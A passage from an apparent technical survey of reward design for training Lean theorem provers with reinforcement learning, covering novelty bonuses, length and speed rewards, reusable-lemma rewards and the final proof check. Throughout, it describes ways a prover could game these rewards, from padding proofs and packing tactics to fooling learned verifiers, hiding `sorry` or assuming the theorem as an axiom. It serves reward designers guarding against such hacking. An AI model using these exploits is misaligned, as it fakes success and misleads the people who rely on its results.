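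Training on the bonus is riskier because the model can learn to produce useless states on every theorem. Suppose a complete proof earns 1 and each new state earns 0.01, even in a failed attempt. A serious attempt with a 1% chance of success that visits ten new states earns 0.11 on average, while an attempt that adds a hundred useless facts earns 1. The bonus would have to be below about 0.0001 per state for the serious attempt to earn more. Even then, GRPO could enlarge the bonus in groups where every attempt fails.

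No published Lean prover appears to have been trained on a bonus for new proof states. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) ran the closest test, outside theorem proving, by training an agent that looks up passages to answer questions. The agent received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and an extra 0.1 if no other attempt in the batch had retrieved the same set of passages. Its range of solvable problems grew less than without the bonus. The run stopped after eight of ten planned passes through the data. The original model also already searched in varied ways, so the result is weak evidence about models that repeat themselves more.

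In Lean, researchers have instead rewarded unusual proofs, and only when they are valid. When He and colleagues rewarded improbable proofs, the number of distinct proofs fell early in training but later recovered. In their other runs, it kept falling. They also skipped groups of attempts that all succeeded, so the model never trained on groups whose rewards differed only because of the bonus. A model could still make a standard proof look unusual by choosing odd variable names, but this affects at most a quarter of the reward. On miniF2F, the final model did about as well as DeepSeek's version trained on the pass-or-fail reward (50.6% against 51.2% with 128 attempts).

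Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, try to keep the variety of the original model's proofs. They aim for a model that writes only valid proofs, in the same relative proportions as the original. If the original writes a standard proof in 20% of attempts, an unusual one in 1%, and fails in the rest, the target model writes the standard proof about 95% of the time and the unusual one about 5%. The pass-or-fail reward is just as high for a model that always writes the standard proof.

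If *p*(*y*) is the target probability of proof *y* and π(*y*) is the current model's, the reward is

$$\min\left(\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha}-1,\ 10\right)$$

A failed proof always gets −1, because its target probability is 0. Suppose training has reduced the unusual proof to 0.5% of attempts and raised the standard one to 99.5%. With α = 0.25, the unusual proof gets a reward of about 4.4 and the standard one about −0.03. The extra reward disappears once the unusual proof is back at its target share, so the reward stops pushing the model to make it more common.

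On 200 held-out theorems, this setting solved more with 256 attempts than any other method Kruszewski and colleagues tested, including He and colleagues' reward. With a single attempt, He and colleagues' reward did better. Among Kruszewski and colleagues' models, those that used more varied tactics and lemmas generally did better with 256 attempts and worse with one. Whether variety helps therefore depends on how many attempts the prover will get.

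## Penalties for long proofs, many tactics and slow checking

Lean accepts any correct proof, however clumsy. Seed-Prover's Lean proof of Problem 1 from the 2025 IMO is 4,357 lines long and has 16 times as many characters as the same proof in ordinary language. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski et al., 2026) attributes such proofs to the outcome reward, which gives a prover no incentive to leave out redundant steps.

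They point out that long proofs are hard for people to follow, slow for Lean to check and possibly harder for other models to learn from. To test the last point, they trained one copy of a model on proofs averaging 147 tokens and another on shortened versions averaging 85 tokens. The second copy did about 2% better on miniF2F. This is a small gain from a single comparison, but it suggests that shorter proofs may help train later provers as well as help human readers.

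Designers usually reward brevity and speed only in proofs that Lean accepts. As with any bonus on success, a model may give up some reliability for a shorter proof. It may also reduce the measured length or checking time without making the proof simpler.

### Five measures of cost

The first section's theorem, "*a* and (*b* and *a*)", shows how much the measure matters. Here are three proofs of it:

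| Proof | Characters | Tokens | Tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five tactics | 51 | 11 | 5 |
| `exact ⟨ha, hb, ha⟩` | 17 | 9 | 1 |
| `simp_all` | 10 | 2 | 1 |

The counts include the opening `by` but not spaces. The token counts follow the rules of Lean Refactor Arena, a 2026 competition that Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak (2026) describe in *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen*. A name of any length is one token, and most punctuation marks count separately.

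The first two proofs produce the same expression in Lean's core language, so going from five tactics to one changes only the notation. The third is the shortest by every measure, but it leaves Lean to find the proof by simplifying the goal with the hypotheses. This is quick here but can be very slow on a harder theorem.

Designers can also measure the time a proof takes to check, either in seconds or in heartbeats, Lean's own count of the work it does while elaborating a proof. Heartbeats don't depend on how busy the computer is. Each measure leaves a model an easy way to improve its score:

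| Measure | How a model could lower it without simplifying the proof |
|---|---|
| Characters | Use one-letter names and avoid lemmas with long names |
| Tokens | Replace an argument with one call to a powerful tactic |
| Tactics | Pack several steps into one command |
| Seconds | Spell out every detail so that Lean has nothing to search for |
| Heartbeats | The same, or move work to where Lean doesn't count it |

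The last risk is probably why Gu and colleagues, before counting heartbeats, turn off a setting that lets Lean elaborate parts of a proof in the background.

### How ProofOptimizer rewards shortening

ProofOptimizer is a 7-billion-parameter model that rewrites proofs that Lean has already accepted. If *x* is the old proof, *y* is the new one and |·| is length in tokens, the reward is

$$R(x,y)=\frac{|x|-|y|}{|x|}$$

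when *y* is valid and no longer than *x*, and 0 otherwise. Cutting a 100-token proof to 40 tokens earns 0.6. The first version of *ProofOptimizer* (2025) printed the formula with |*y*| − |*x*| on top, which would have made every successful shortening worth less than a failure. The 2026 version corrects this.

A length reward is much safer when the model is rewriting a finished proof. If it attempts a drastic cut and fails, the original still proves the theorem. A prover with a length bonus in its own reward has no earlier proof to fall back on.

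Gu and colleagues train with GRPO in groups of eight rewrites but don't divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation. If seven rewrites fail, the eighth gets an advantage of 0.0175 if it removes 2% of the tokens and 0.7 if it removes 80%. Dividing by the standard deviation would make these two advantages equal.

They compared reinforcement learning with expert iteration, using 145,000 proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2 as training material. In each round of expert iteration, the model writes four new versions of every proof, and the program keeps the shortest valid one. It trains the model on that version only if it is at least 20% shorter, so trivial savings don't count. The reinforcement learning run started after two such rounds. The table gives the average reduction in length, counting a failed rewrite as no reduction:

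| Model | miniF2F, 1 attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, 1 attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on shortening | 17.6% | 56.2% | 3.9% | 20.5% |
| Expert iteration, two rounds | 45.1% | 70.6% | 6.9% | 24.7% |
| Expert iteration, three rounds | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on the test proofs | 72.5% | 73.4% | 23.8% | 24.2% |

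Reinforcement learning did clearly better than a third round of expert iteration with one attempt, but worse with 32. Gu and colleagues attribute the worse result to a loss of variety, which He and colleagues also found in ordinary provers. On PutnamBench, the best-of-32 result fell from 24.7% to 21.1%. On miniF2F it hardly changed, so reinforcement learning mostly made the model more likely to find on its first attempt what it could already find in 32.

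Some of the improvement with one attempt may come from the model producing valid rewrites more often, rather than shorter ones. After three rounds of expert iteration, 63.2% of its miniF2F rewrites were valid, so an average reduction of 49.0% over all rewrites implies a reduction of about 78% in the valid ones. If valid rewrites stayed that short, raising their share to 82% would be enough to explain the 63.6% average reduction.

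The last row in the table comes from training on the same proofs the model has to shorten. That would be cheating if the test measured general skill, but it is a reasonable way to shorten a particular collection of proofs.

Repeating the process helped more than any change in training. In each round, the expert-iteration model generates many rewrites of the shortest version found so far. After eight rounds and about 2,400 rewrites per proof, the average miniF2F proof had shrunk from 334 tokens to 75, and the average PutnamBench proof from 1,468 to 811. With a much larger budget, Seed-Prover's proof of the IMO problem shrank by 43.8% but was still 20,506 tokens long.

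### Repairs that make proofs longer

Gu and colleagues also tried to rescue failed rewrites by giving them to Goedel-Prover-V2 with Lean's error messages. As a way of getting valid proofs, this worked well on miniF2F. As a way of getting short ones, it mostly failed:

| | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| Failed rewrites | 4,564 | 3,512 |
| Successfully repaired | 2,840 | 613 |
| Repaired and shorter than the best existing rewrite | 76 | 5 |
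| The same, after automatic removal of useless tactics | 137 | 11 |

Most repaired proofs were longer than the originals, let alone the rewrites. The repair model had learned to get proofs accepted and had no reward for keeping them short, so it presumably added whatever steps would remove the errors. Putting the same effort into new rewrites gave better results.

A designer who combines repair with a length reward should compare the repaired proof's length with that of the original proof, not the broken draft. The draft may be short only because it leaves out a necessary part of the argument.

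### Shorter proofs that take longer to check

Most of ProofOptimizer's short proofs are also faster to check. Of the 194 miniF2F proofs, 114 became more than 10% faster and 56 became more than 50% faster. But a few became much slower, usually because the model replaced an efficient argument with brute force. For example, the tactic `interval_cases` splits a claim about a bounded whole number into one case for each value. A proof for all *n* below 1,000 can take one short line of code and still make Lean check a thousand cases.

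Gu and colleagues then kept the same model but had the program select the rewrite with the fewest heartbeats in each round, instead of the fewest tokens. The number of proofs that became more than 10% faster rose to 138, and the number more than 50% faster rose to 81. None became noticeably slower, partly because the program never replaces a proof with one that needs more heartbeats. The proofs were slightly longer than those selected for fewest tokens, but still far shorter than the originals.

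Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Refactor*, found a larger conflict between length and speed. Their system gives a general-purpose model advice from a collection of 9,237 rewriting strategies, each with a label that records how much it usually speeds up a proof. The system can pick strategies only by how well they fit the proof, or it can rank the suitable ones by speed. Lu and colleagues measured both versions on miniF2F, along with the short proofs that Gu and colleagues had released:

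| Method | Average relative change in checking time | Average time saved per proof |
|---|---|---|
| ProofOptimizer | 12.9% increase | 0.97 seconds |
| Lean Refactor, best-fitting strategies | 104.0% increase | 1.46 seconds |
| Lean Refactor, strategies ranked by speed | 30.2% decrease | 3.14 seconds |

The first two rows show an average relative increase in checking time but a positive average saving. This can happen when a few quick proofs become very slow. Suppose nineteen proofs go from 10 seconds to 5, and one goes from 1 second to 21. The average saving is 3.75 seconds, but the average relative change is an increase of 52.5%.

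A designer who wants to reward speed has to choose between these two averages. Rewarding seconds saved would make the one bad proof in this example count as a minor loss, while rewarding the relative change would make it outweigh all the others.

The conflict was weaker on PutnamBench, where the proofs are longer. All versions of Lean Refactor saved time there, and ranking by speed raised the average saving from 37.1% to 42.6%. Long machine-written proofs probably contain so many useless steps that removing them helps with both aims.

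### Three quality bonuses in a prover's own reward

Ji and colleagues tried to get better proofs directly from the prover. They tested three bonuses, one at a time, on top of the usual reward for an accepted proof, using their version of Kimina-Prover with repair. The first depends on the number of tactics. The second is the average of the tactics' preset scores, which reflect how much work each tactic automates. The third, the open-goals bonus from the section on subgoals, gives a tactic max(0, 1 − *g*′/*g*) if it changes the number of open goals from *g* to *g*′.

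| Bonus | miniF2F, 32 attempts | Difference in problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | |
| Tactic count | 69.2% | +2 |
| Automation level | 68.0% | −1 |
| Fewer open goals | 67.2% | −3 |

Differences of one to three problems out of 244 are too small to rank the bonuses. Ji and colleagues report only how many theorems the model proved, not whether the proofs became shorter or clearer, which the bonuses were meant to encourage.

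A further problem with the best result is that its bonus formula, as printed, favours long proofs. Ji and colleagues explain that fewer tactics often mean a more elegant proof, but their printed formula adds the number of tactics to the reward with a weight of 1. Suppose four of eight attempts fail and earn 0, three succeed with 5 tactics and earn 6, and one succeeds with 40 tactics and earns 41. The three short proofs earn less than the average of about 7.4, so training would discourage them.

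Putting a minus sign in front of the count wouldn't fix this, because a 20-tactic proof would then earn −19, which is much worse than failing. The program Ji and colleagues ran may have scaled the count in a way the paper leaves out, but readers can't tell from the paper whether the two extra problems came from rewarding short proofs or long ones.

The automation bonus is easy to exploit even if the formula is right. Because it is an average, a model can raise it by proving irrelevant facts, such as 1 + 1 = 2, with powerful tactics like `norm_num`. The bonus also rewards the heavy automation that made some of ProofOptimizer's proofs slow to check.

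### A cost for every tactic

AlphaProof uses a simpler penalty that subtracts reward for every tactic. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) adapts the idea to Tamarin, a tool that analyses security protocols, and sets the penalty at 1 per step. A 12-step proof then has a total reward of −12, and a search that loops, such as by alternating `intro` and `revert`, loses more reward with each step.

Like Kim and Yun's negative tactic scores, this penalty could teach a model to give up early, since a failure after 2 steps is penalized less than a 30-step proof. AlphaProof largely avoids this because it doesn't train its tactics on failed attempts. The penalty mainly helps its critic choose between routes to a proof.

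The remaining weakness is that if every command carries a penalty of 1, a model can reduce its total penalty by making each command do more, as REAP's prover did.

For Tamarin, *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* adds a penalty for the time that each step takes:

$$\frac{\min(\Delta t,\;t_{\text{clip}})}{t_{\text{clip}}}$$

Here Δ*t* is the time in seconds and *t*clip is a ceiling. With a ceiling of 10 seconds, a 4-second step gets a penalty of 0.4, and any step of 10 seconds or more gets a penalty of 1. This discourages packing, because a command that does the work of five usually takes longer. A 10-second step and a 100-second step get the same penalty, so the method adds a separate penalty for steps that exceed a time limit. If such a step fails again with a longer limit, the search never retries it. A third penalty discourages steps that leave the search with more options to consider.

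### Time limits as a hidden penalty

Almost every training program stops Lean after a fixed time, which penalizes proofs that are slow to check even if the designer didn't intend it. With a 15-second limit, a valid proof that takes 16 seconds to check earns no more than a wrong one.

Kim and Yun compared time limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds for their tactic-level method. The 5-second limit gave the worst results because even fairly simple proofs often took longer, so the model got too few rewards. The other three limits did much better. The 15-second limit was the best overall, and 10 or 15 seconds sometimes beat 30.

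A longer time limit can only increase the number of valid proofs accepted, so it is surprising that 30 seconds wasn't the best. Kim and Yun suggest that a tighter limit discards overcomplicated proofs and steers the model towards concise ones, which are less likely to contain mistakes. That is plausible for their model, which writes Lean code with no reasoning in ordinary language. But the order of the three longer limits could be partly luck, as with their other comparisons.

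Whether a proof is too slow also depends on the computer. If Lean takes 14 seconds to check a proof on an idle machine and 17 on a busy one, and the time limit falls between the two, the same proof may earn a reward of 1 in one training step and 0 in the next. A limit in heartbeats would avoid this.

A short time limit saves computation, and *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) tests another way to save it. The paper trains an 8-billion-parameter prover with a hybrid reward, in which a learned model predicts whether Lean would accept some proofs and Lean checks the rest. For comparison, it trains the same prover with Lean alone, once with a limit of 60 seconds per proof and once with a limit of 13 seconds. The 13-second run takes about as long per batch as the hybrid.

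All three versions improved pass@1, and the hybrid ended higher than the 13-second version. The learned model can reward valid proofs that Lean doesn't finish checking in time. In one test, it accepted 80.1% of the valid proofs that had received no reward from Lean.

When a predictor decides the reward, the prover can earn it without a valid proof. In the paper's experiments with weaker predictors, the prover learned to write invalid proofs that they accepted. By step 250, one predictor was accepting 74.1% of invalid proofs and another 99.6%. A strict time limit denies reward to some valid proofs but never rewards an invalid one, so it is the safer way to save time unless the predictor is very good and Lean keeps checking a large sample of its verdicts.

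### Proofs that are short, fast and still work next year

Lean and its library change almost weekly, so a proof that passes today may fail after an update. One might expect short proofs to be more fragile, because they rely on powerful tactics whose behaviour can change. Lu and colleagues tested this by taking miniF2F proofs written for version 4.19.0 of Lean and checking them again in later versions:

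| Lean version | Lean Refactor | ProofOptimizer | Original long proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.20.1 | 194 | 194 | 194 |
| 4.26.0 | 168 | 162 | 141 |
| 4.29.0 | 166 | 161 | 140 |

The short proofs more often kept working after updates. A long proof has more lines that an update can break, and on these problems that seems to have mattered more than any dependence on automation. On PutnamBench, however, the original proofs survived updates more often than either set of shortened proofs. Length is therefore a poor guide to whether a proof will survive an update, and a designer who cares about this has to test for it directly.

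Lean Refactor Arena's score averages the percentage saved in tokens, the percentage saved in heartbeats, and the percentage of required Lean versions in which the proof works. If the proof fails in the main version, the score is 0. Halving the tokens adds 16.7 points, while doubling the heartbeats subtracts 33.3, so replacing an argument with brute force usually doesn't raise the score.

Milikic and colleagues won the competition's track for open-source models with an average of 82.18. Their system used a Qwen model with no extra training and nearly 48 hours of search on four graphics processors. It kept a change only if the proof still worked in every required version and the score rose by more than 0.02 points.

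Much of their setup protects the score from tricks. The model may change only the proof, because it could otherwise move the argument into a helper lemma that the tokenizer doesn't count. It may not define new syntax, which could shrink any proof to one word. The program also checks that the statement is unchanged and that the theorem doesn't already exist earlier in the file, since the proof could then cite it. A training reward would need the same rules, since a model trained on the score has far more chances to find a gap in them.

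None of these scores measures whether a person can read the proof. In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) train a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite proofs for one of three aims: fewer tactics, fewer named library lemmas, or more separate subproofs. Their training pairs always rank a valid, improved proof above a failed one, so the model never learns to prefer a short proof that doesn't work. They acknowledge that all three measures are proxies and that they haven't tested whether Lean library maintainers prefer the results.

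One of their own examples shows why that matters. The rewrite replaces about ten tactics with `simp_all`, a list of facts, and `aesop`, a tactic that searches for a proof automatically. The original showed how to prove each direction of an "if and only if" statement. The new version is much shorter, but a reader learns little from it except which facts Lean needed.

Ahuja and colleagues point out that counting named lemmas has a similar flaw, because `simp` and `omega` can use many library facts without naming them. A proof that uses these tactics can look more self-contained while depending just as much on the library.

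Rewarding a higher count of subproofs tends to favor longer proofs instead. In another example from Ahuja and colleagues, the original proof is a single library lemma followed by two short tactics. The rewrite splits it into two named steps, and the first only restates the library lemma for the case at hand. The researchers filter out trivial and duplicate subproofs before counting, but they say that some questionable ones get through.

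## Rewards for lemmas that can be reused

Most provers discard their lemmas once they finish a theorem. A prover could instead keep them, as mathematicians do, by storing each lemma it proves in a growing library. The outcome reward does little to encourage lemmas worth storing, because a lemma that helps with fifty later theorems adds nothing to the reward for the theorem that prompted it. A reward for reusable lemmas would have to depend on theorems that the prover hasn't attempted yet.

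### Three measures of a lemma's value

A designer could count the later proofs that use a lemma. Another option is compression, which measures how much shorter the lemma makes the whole collection of proofs. If a lemma has a proof of *L* lines, *u* later proofs use it and each call takes one line, then the number of lines saved is

$$uL-(L+u)$$

because without the lemma each of those proofs would need its own copy of the argument. The third measure is a removal test. The designer takes the lemma out of the library, lets the prover attempt the later theorems again and counts how many fewer it proves.

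These measures can disagree completely. In this example, with invented numbers, the prover has stored three lemmas and then attempts 100 theorems:

| Lemma | Lines in its proof | Later uses | Lines saved | Theorems lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares are never negative (already in Lean's library) | 1 | 40 | −1 | 0 |
| A routine calculation with remainders | 30 | 10 | 260 | 1 |
| An unusual inequality | 60 | 3 | 117 | 3 |

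Each measure ranks a different lemma first. If the prover loses its own lemma about squares, it can use the library's version. If it loses the calculation with remainders, it can usually redo it with 30 extra lines. But if it loses the inequality, it can't find it again and proves none of the three theorems.

### LEGO-Prover's single-use lemmas

*LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes the best-known attempt to build a growing library of lemmas. The system uses ChatGPT, with no extra training, to write Isabelle proofs. Its prover requests lemmas that might help with a problem, retrieves similar ones from the library and writes a proof. Its evolver tries to prove the requested lemmas and rewrites stored ones in more general forms. A new lemma enters the library if Isabelle accepts it and its text isn't too similar to an existing lemma's.

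The library grew to 22,532 lemmas, some of them trivial or already in Isabelle's own library. LEGO-Prover solved 57.0% of the miniF2F validation problems and 50.0% of the test problems, up from previous bests of 48.0% and 45.5%. With 50 attempts per problem, removing the library and the evolver lowered the validation score from 50.4% to 47.1%, a loss of about eight problems. According to the paper, retrieved lemmas helped with 24% of the 135 solved problems examined. In about half of those cases the proof contained the retrieved lemma itself, and in the rest it contained a new lemma modelled on it.

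That figure counts lemmas that helped with one proof, but a library is only worth keeping if its lemmas help with several. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) searched the released logs for lemmas that appeared in at least two solutions. Of more than 20,000 lemmas, 1,233 had been included in the prover's prompt in a successful attempt, and exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. A looser search for the lemma's name alone found six that appeared in two solutions and none in three.

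They also gave each problem its own library, so that lemmas could not be shared between problems. This version solved only one problem fewer than the original. The test covered just 12 problems, which, as they acknowledge, gives a shared library little opportunity to help. They suggest that LEGO-Prover's gains came mainly from retrying failed lemmas.

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, then looked for indirect reuse, in which a prover adapts a stored lemma instead of copying it. They measured how much of a lemma's text must be deleted or replaced to match part of a proof. Retrieved lemmas matched text in single proofs more than other lemmas did, but they were no more likely to match text in two proofs. The lemmas apparently helped with one problem but were too specific to help with the next.

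The follow-up also found that each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about 6 to 14 times as much as an attempt by Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that turns an ordinary-language proof into an Isabelle one. When both used GPT-4o mini with equal budgets, LEGO-Prover solved 17.5% of miniF2F and Draft-Sketch-Prove solved 35.9%. With stronger models, LEGO-Prover did equally well or slightly worse, though those tests used at most a fifth of the problems.

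These results are strong evidence against the usefulness of LEGO-Prover's library. They are weaker evidence against the usefulness of libraries in general, because miniF2F mixes many kinds of competition problem and Isabelle's library already contains much of what those problems have in common.

### Extracting lemmas from finished proofs

A program can look for useful lemmas in existing proofs instead of asking a model to invent them. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this for Metamath in *REFACTOR*. To make training examples, they took a human proof that cites a theorem and replaced the citation with the theorem's own proof. A neural network then learned to mark the inserted part. On unseen theorems, it marked exactly the right part 19.6% of the time. Some of its other answers were also valid theorems. Combined with the theorems it found in the original human proofs, these gave 1,923 new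 theorems.

When a program rewrote the Metamath library with these theorems, it used 684 of them a total of 159,376 times. This removed about 408,000 proof steps, fewer than three per use. The 16 theorems from the original human proofs averaged 733.5 uses each, but one theorem accounted for 73% of the total. A reward based on the number of uses would therefore go mostly to a few very common shortcuts.

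Zhou and colleagues then trained a prover on the rewritten library. It proved 632 of 2,720 test theorems, compared with 557 for the same prover trained on the original library. Of the 632 proofs, 31% used a new theorem. The new theorems probably helped directly, but the rewriting also shortened the training proofs, which could explain part of the gain.

*Automated Discovery of Tactic Libraries for Interactive Theorem Proving* (2025) uses a similar method to extract custom tactics. Access to these tactics raised the success rate of a prover based on a language model from 22% to 60% on 50 test theorems. The theorems were chosen partly because an extracted tactic appears in their rewritten proofs, so the experiment shows that a relevant tactic helps but doesn't measure how often one is available.

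Lemmas extracted from a proof tend to keep details specific to that proof. *Proof-Refactor* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a Lean proof that *s* ∩ *t* = *t* ∩ *s* for any sets *s* and *t*. The extraction tool turns the two halves of the proof into two lemmas that are identical except that *s* and *t* are swapped, so one general lemma could replace both. The system therefore has a separate stage in which a language model designs more general lemmas from the extracted ones.

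Fu and colleagues use a language model to judge rewritten proofs against a list of criteria, rather than making a single number the goal. They warn that counting new lemmas may reward "fake modularity", such as lemmas that merely wrap an existing result or that no proof uses. On PutnamBench proofs, the judge gave their system an average score of 4.19, compared with 3.75 for a standard refactoring tool. In a sample of 28 problems, human reviewers preferred the same version as the judge 75% of the time. Each test covered a single file, so the scores don't show whether the new lemmas would help prove other theorems.

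### A smaller library with more reuse

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DreamProver*, report much better results with a small library for each area of mathematics. (One of them, Xujie Si, also worked on both critiques of LEGO-Prover.) Their system alternates between two stages. In the first, it attempts about 100 training theorems and collects the intermediate results. In the second, it groups similar results, asks a language model for general lemmas that would help prove each group, and keeps the ones it can prove. It also removes near-duplicates and, when the library is full, the least-used lemmas. The library stays below 100 lemmas.

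They tested the libraries on separate theorems from the same areas:

| Area | Lemmas in library | Lemmas used | Total uses | Proofs that use the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 41 | 35 | 93 | 71 of 104 |
| Number theory | 75 | 29 | 37 | 29 of 37 |
| Combinatorics | 39 | 19 | 23 | 18 of 26 |

The lemmas come from training theorems, so even one use in a test proof shows that a lemma carried over to a new problem. Repeated use was common only for inequalities. At least 21 of the 29 lemmas used in number theory were used only once, as were at least 15 of the 19 in combinatorics.

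DreamProver proved 104 of 154 inequalities with its library and 55 without it. A version that didn't group similar results built an oversized library and proved 53, no better than having no library. DreamProver also used about half as many tokens per test problem as Hilbert, a comparable system without such a library, but that count excludes the tokens used to build the library.

Strong provers can manage without a permanent library of their own lemmas. As Zhang and colleagues point out, Seed-Prover keeps a pool of lemmas for each problem but doesn't carry it over to the next. *HILBERT* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) solved 462 of 660 PutnamBench problems by splitting each theorem into subgoals and searching Lean's existing library. Competition problems are meant to be solved from scratch, so a permanent library probably matters more in a long research project, where many theorems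 share unfamiliar definitions.

### Has anyone trained a model on reuse?

None of these provers has a reinforcement-learning reward for reuse. LEGO-Prover and DreamProver prompt existing models, and REFACTOR's network learns from labelled examples. DreamProver selects lemmas partly by use, but this changes the library, not the model. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) suggest trying GRPO with a reward possibly based on compression, but no published prover appears to have done so.

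The closest experiment trained an agent that writes code to operate everyday apps. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, gave the agent two similar tasks in a row and let it save functions, or skills, from the first task for use in the second. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the outcome rewards, and let *u* be 1 if the second task uses a skill from the first and 0 otherwise. The total rewards are

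$$\begin{aligned}
R_1&=r_1+u\cdot\mathbf 1[r_1=1\text{ and }r_2=1]\\
R_2&=r_2+u\cdot\mathbf 1[r_2=1]
\end{aligned}$$

where **1**[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore earns more on the first task if its skill turns out to be part of a success on the second.

The test tasks come in sets of three similar tasks. The agent completed all three in 60.7% of sets, compared with 55.4% for an agent trained with the same library but only the outcome reward. Emptying the first agent's library lowered its figure to 54.8%, so the agent benefited from its skills. But its success rate on individual tasks hardly changed (72.0% with the library and 71.4% without).

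The agent earns this bonus only when it succeeds, but any use of a skill counts, however pointless. Suppose an agent succeeds at each of two tasks 90% of the time when it works directly, but only 80% of the time when it uses a needless skill. Working directly earns an average of 1.8 over the two tasks. If the two successes are independent, using the skill earns an average of 1.6 from the outcomes, 0.64 from the first bonus and 0.8 from the second, for a total of 3.04. Wang and colleagues don't report that their agent did this, and its higher success rate suggests that the skills were of some use.

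### How a prover could collect a reuse reward

A theorem prover would have similar opportunities, and which ones pay depends on the measure:

| Behaviour | Number of uses | Lines saved | Removal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls its own lemma needlessly | High reward | Negative | None |
| Stores a restatement of a library fact | High reward | About zero | None |
| Repeats a clumsy argument, then stores it as a lemma | High reward | High reward | None |
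| Stores a later theorem as a lemma | Small reward | About zero | High reward |

Rewarding compression discourages needless lemma calls, since each one adds a line. But if the reward measures savings against the prover's own earlier proofs, the prover can gain by padding them. It could write the same 30-line detour in ten proofs, move it into a lemma and appear to save 260 lines. Measuring savings against the shortest known proof of each theorem would remove most of that reward.

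Restatements are easy to produce by accident, as LEGO-Prover's library shows. Its filter compares new lemmas with stored ones, so it can't exclude a lemma that restates a fact found only in Isabelle's own library. In Lean, a program could run the `exact?` tactic, which searches the library for a result that closes the goal, and reject any lemma that `exact?` proves.

A lemma that contains the answer is harder to deal with. If the prover can see a later theorem, it can store that theorem as a lemma. Removing the lemma might then lower the success rate on the theorem from 100% to 0%, even though the lemma helps with nothing else. This is plausible, since LEGO-Prover's evolver had access to the statements of all the test problems. The prover must still find a valid proof, but it has only moved the work earlier. Hiding the later theorems while the prover writes its lemmas prevents this, and rewarding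 only lemmas that help with several different theorems reduces it.

### When the reward arrives too late

Suppose a prover stores a lemma while working on its 10th theorem and first uses it on its 400th. By then the model may have been updated hundreds of times, but GRPO is designed to compare attempts by a recent version of the model. If the designer also discounts the reward by 1% for each theorem in between, only about 2% of the original reward remains.

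Even a good lemma may go unrewarded, because a search program has to retrieve it before the prover can reuse it. For some problems in the 2025 study of LEGO-Prover, none of the retrieved lemmas was also retrieved for another problem, so reuse couldn't have helped with those problems, however well the prover worked.

Wang and colleagues shorten the delay to one task by training on pairs of similar tasks. A designer could pair theorems in the same way, but might then get lemmas that suit only the pair. *Skill1* (2026) instead trains agents with a library of skills and keeps a running score for each skill, based on the results of tasks for which the agent retrieved it. The reward for writing a new skill is the current task's result minus the best score among the retrieved skills. If the task succeeds (a result of 1) and the best score is 0.6, the reward is 0.4.

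That reward is immediate, but it is based on a guess that a success is worth saving when it comes where existing skills often fail. The new skill's later results change its running score, which affects how the model learns to rank skills, but they don't change the reward for writing it. The program also updates the score of every retrieved skill, whether or not the agent used it, so a useless skill can get a high score if it is retrieved for easy tasks.

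### What a removal test costs

The removal test is less easily skewed by needless lemma calls than ProD-RL's test, which deletes a lemma from a finished proof. In the removal test, the prover makes a fresh attempt and can leave out the needless call.

Fresh attempts take a lot of compute, however. If a lemma raises the average success rate from 50% to 52%, the designer needs about 5,000 attempts with the lemma and 5,000 without it before the difference is twice its standard error. Testing 100 lemmas this way takes about half a million attempts, even if all the tests share the same attempts with the full library. Testing each lemma only on theorems whose proofs used it takes far fewer attempts. But the designer must then run new attempts with the lemma too, because the theorems were chosen for their earlier successes, and counting those successes would make the lemma look better than it is.

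In *RLAD*, Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025) used a related reward for mathematics in ordinary language. One model writes a hint for a problem, such as a useful lemma or technique, and its reward is the success rate of a second model that reads the hint. This reward also took too much compute to calculate continuously during training, so they calculated it in batches. After training, the second model solved 42.5% of the problems from a 2025 competition with hints and 38.0% without. They also guarded against hints that give away the answer. For the initial examples, they checked that a model couldn't answer correctly from the hint alone in 16 attempts, and during training another language model looked for leaked answers.

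Their reward measures how much a lemma helps with the current problem rather than how reusable it is. As with the plan score in *Learning to Plan by Looking Back*, a high value may only mean that the problem was easy. A removal test would correct that, but if the library contains two versions of the same useful lemma, removing either one changes nothing, so both earn zero. The designer would have to remove near-duplicates first or test them as a group.

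A prover rewarded for the difference between its success rates with and without a lemma could also increase that difference by doing worse without the lemma. Qu and colleagues gave their solver no reward for correct answers without a hint, so that it would learn to use hints, but its success rate without them still rose during training. Running the removal test with a separate, frozen prover would take away the incentive to fail without the lemma, though the designer would have to update the frozen prover from time to time, as with a frozen critic.

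## Checking the final proof and detecting a gamed reward

The safety arguments for the rewards described so far assume that only a valid proof can pass the final check. If a model gets an invalid proof past the check, it collects the outcome reward and any attached bonuses. A designer therefore has to secure the final check before turning to auxiliary rewards.

### What the final check must include

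It isn't enough that a file compiles without errors. The check has four requirements, each of which closes off a different trick:

| Requirement | What a model could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| The statement and every definition it uses match the original | Prove an easier theorem under the same name |
| The proof doesn't depend on `sorry`, even through a lemma | Leave the hard part in a lemma without a proof |
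| The proof uses only permitted axioms | Assume the theorem as an axiom |
| The kernel checks the finished proof again, outside the session that ran the model's code | Interfere with Lean while it processes the file |

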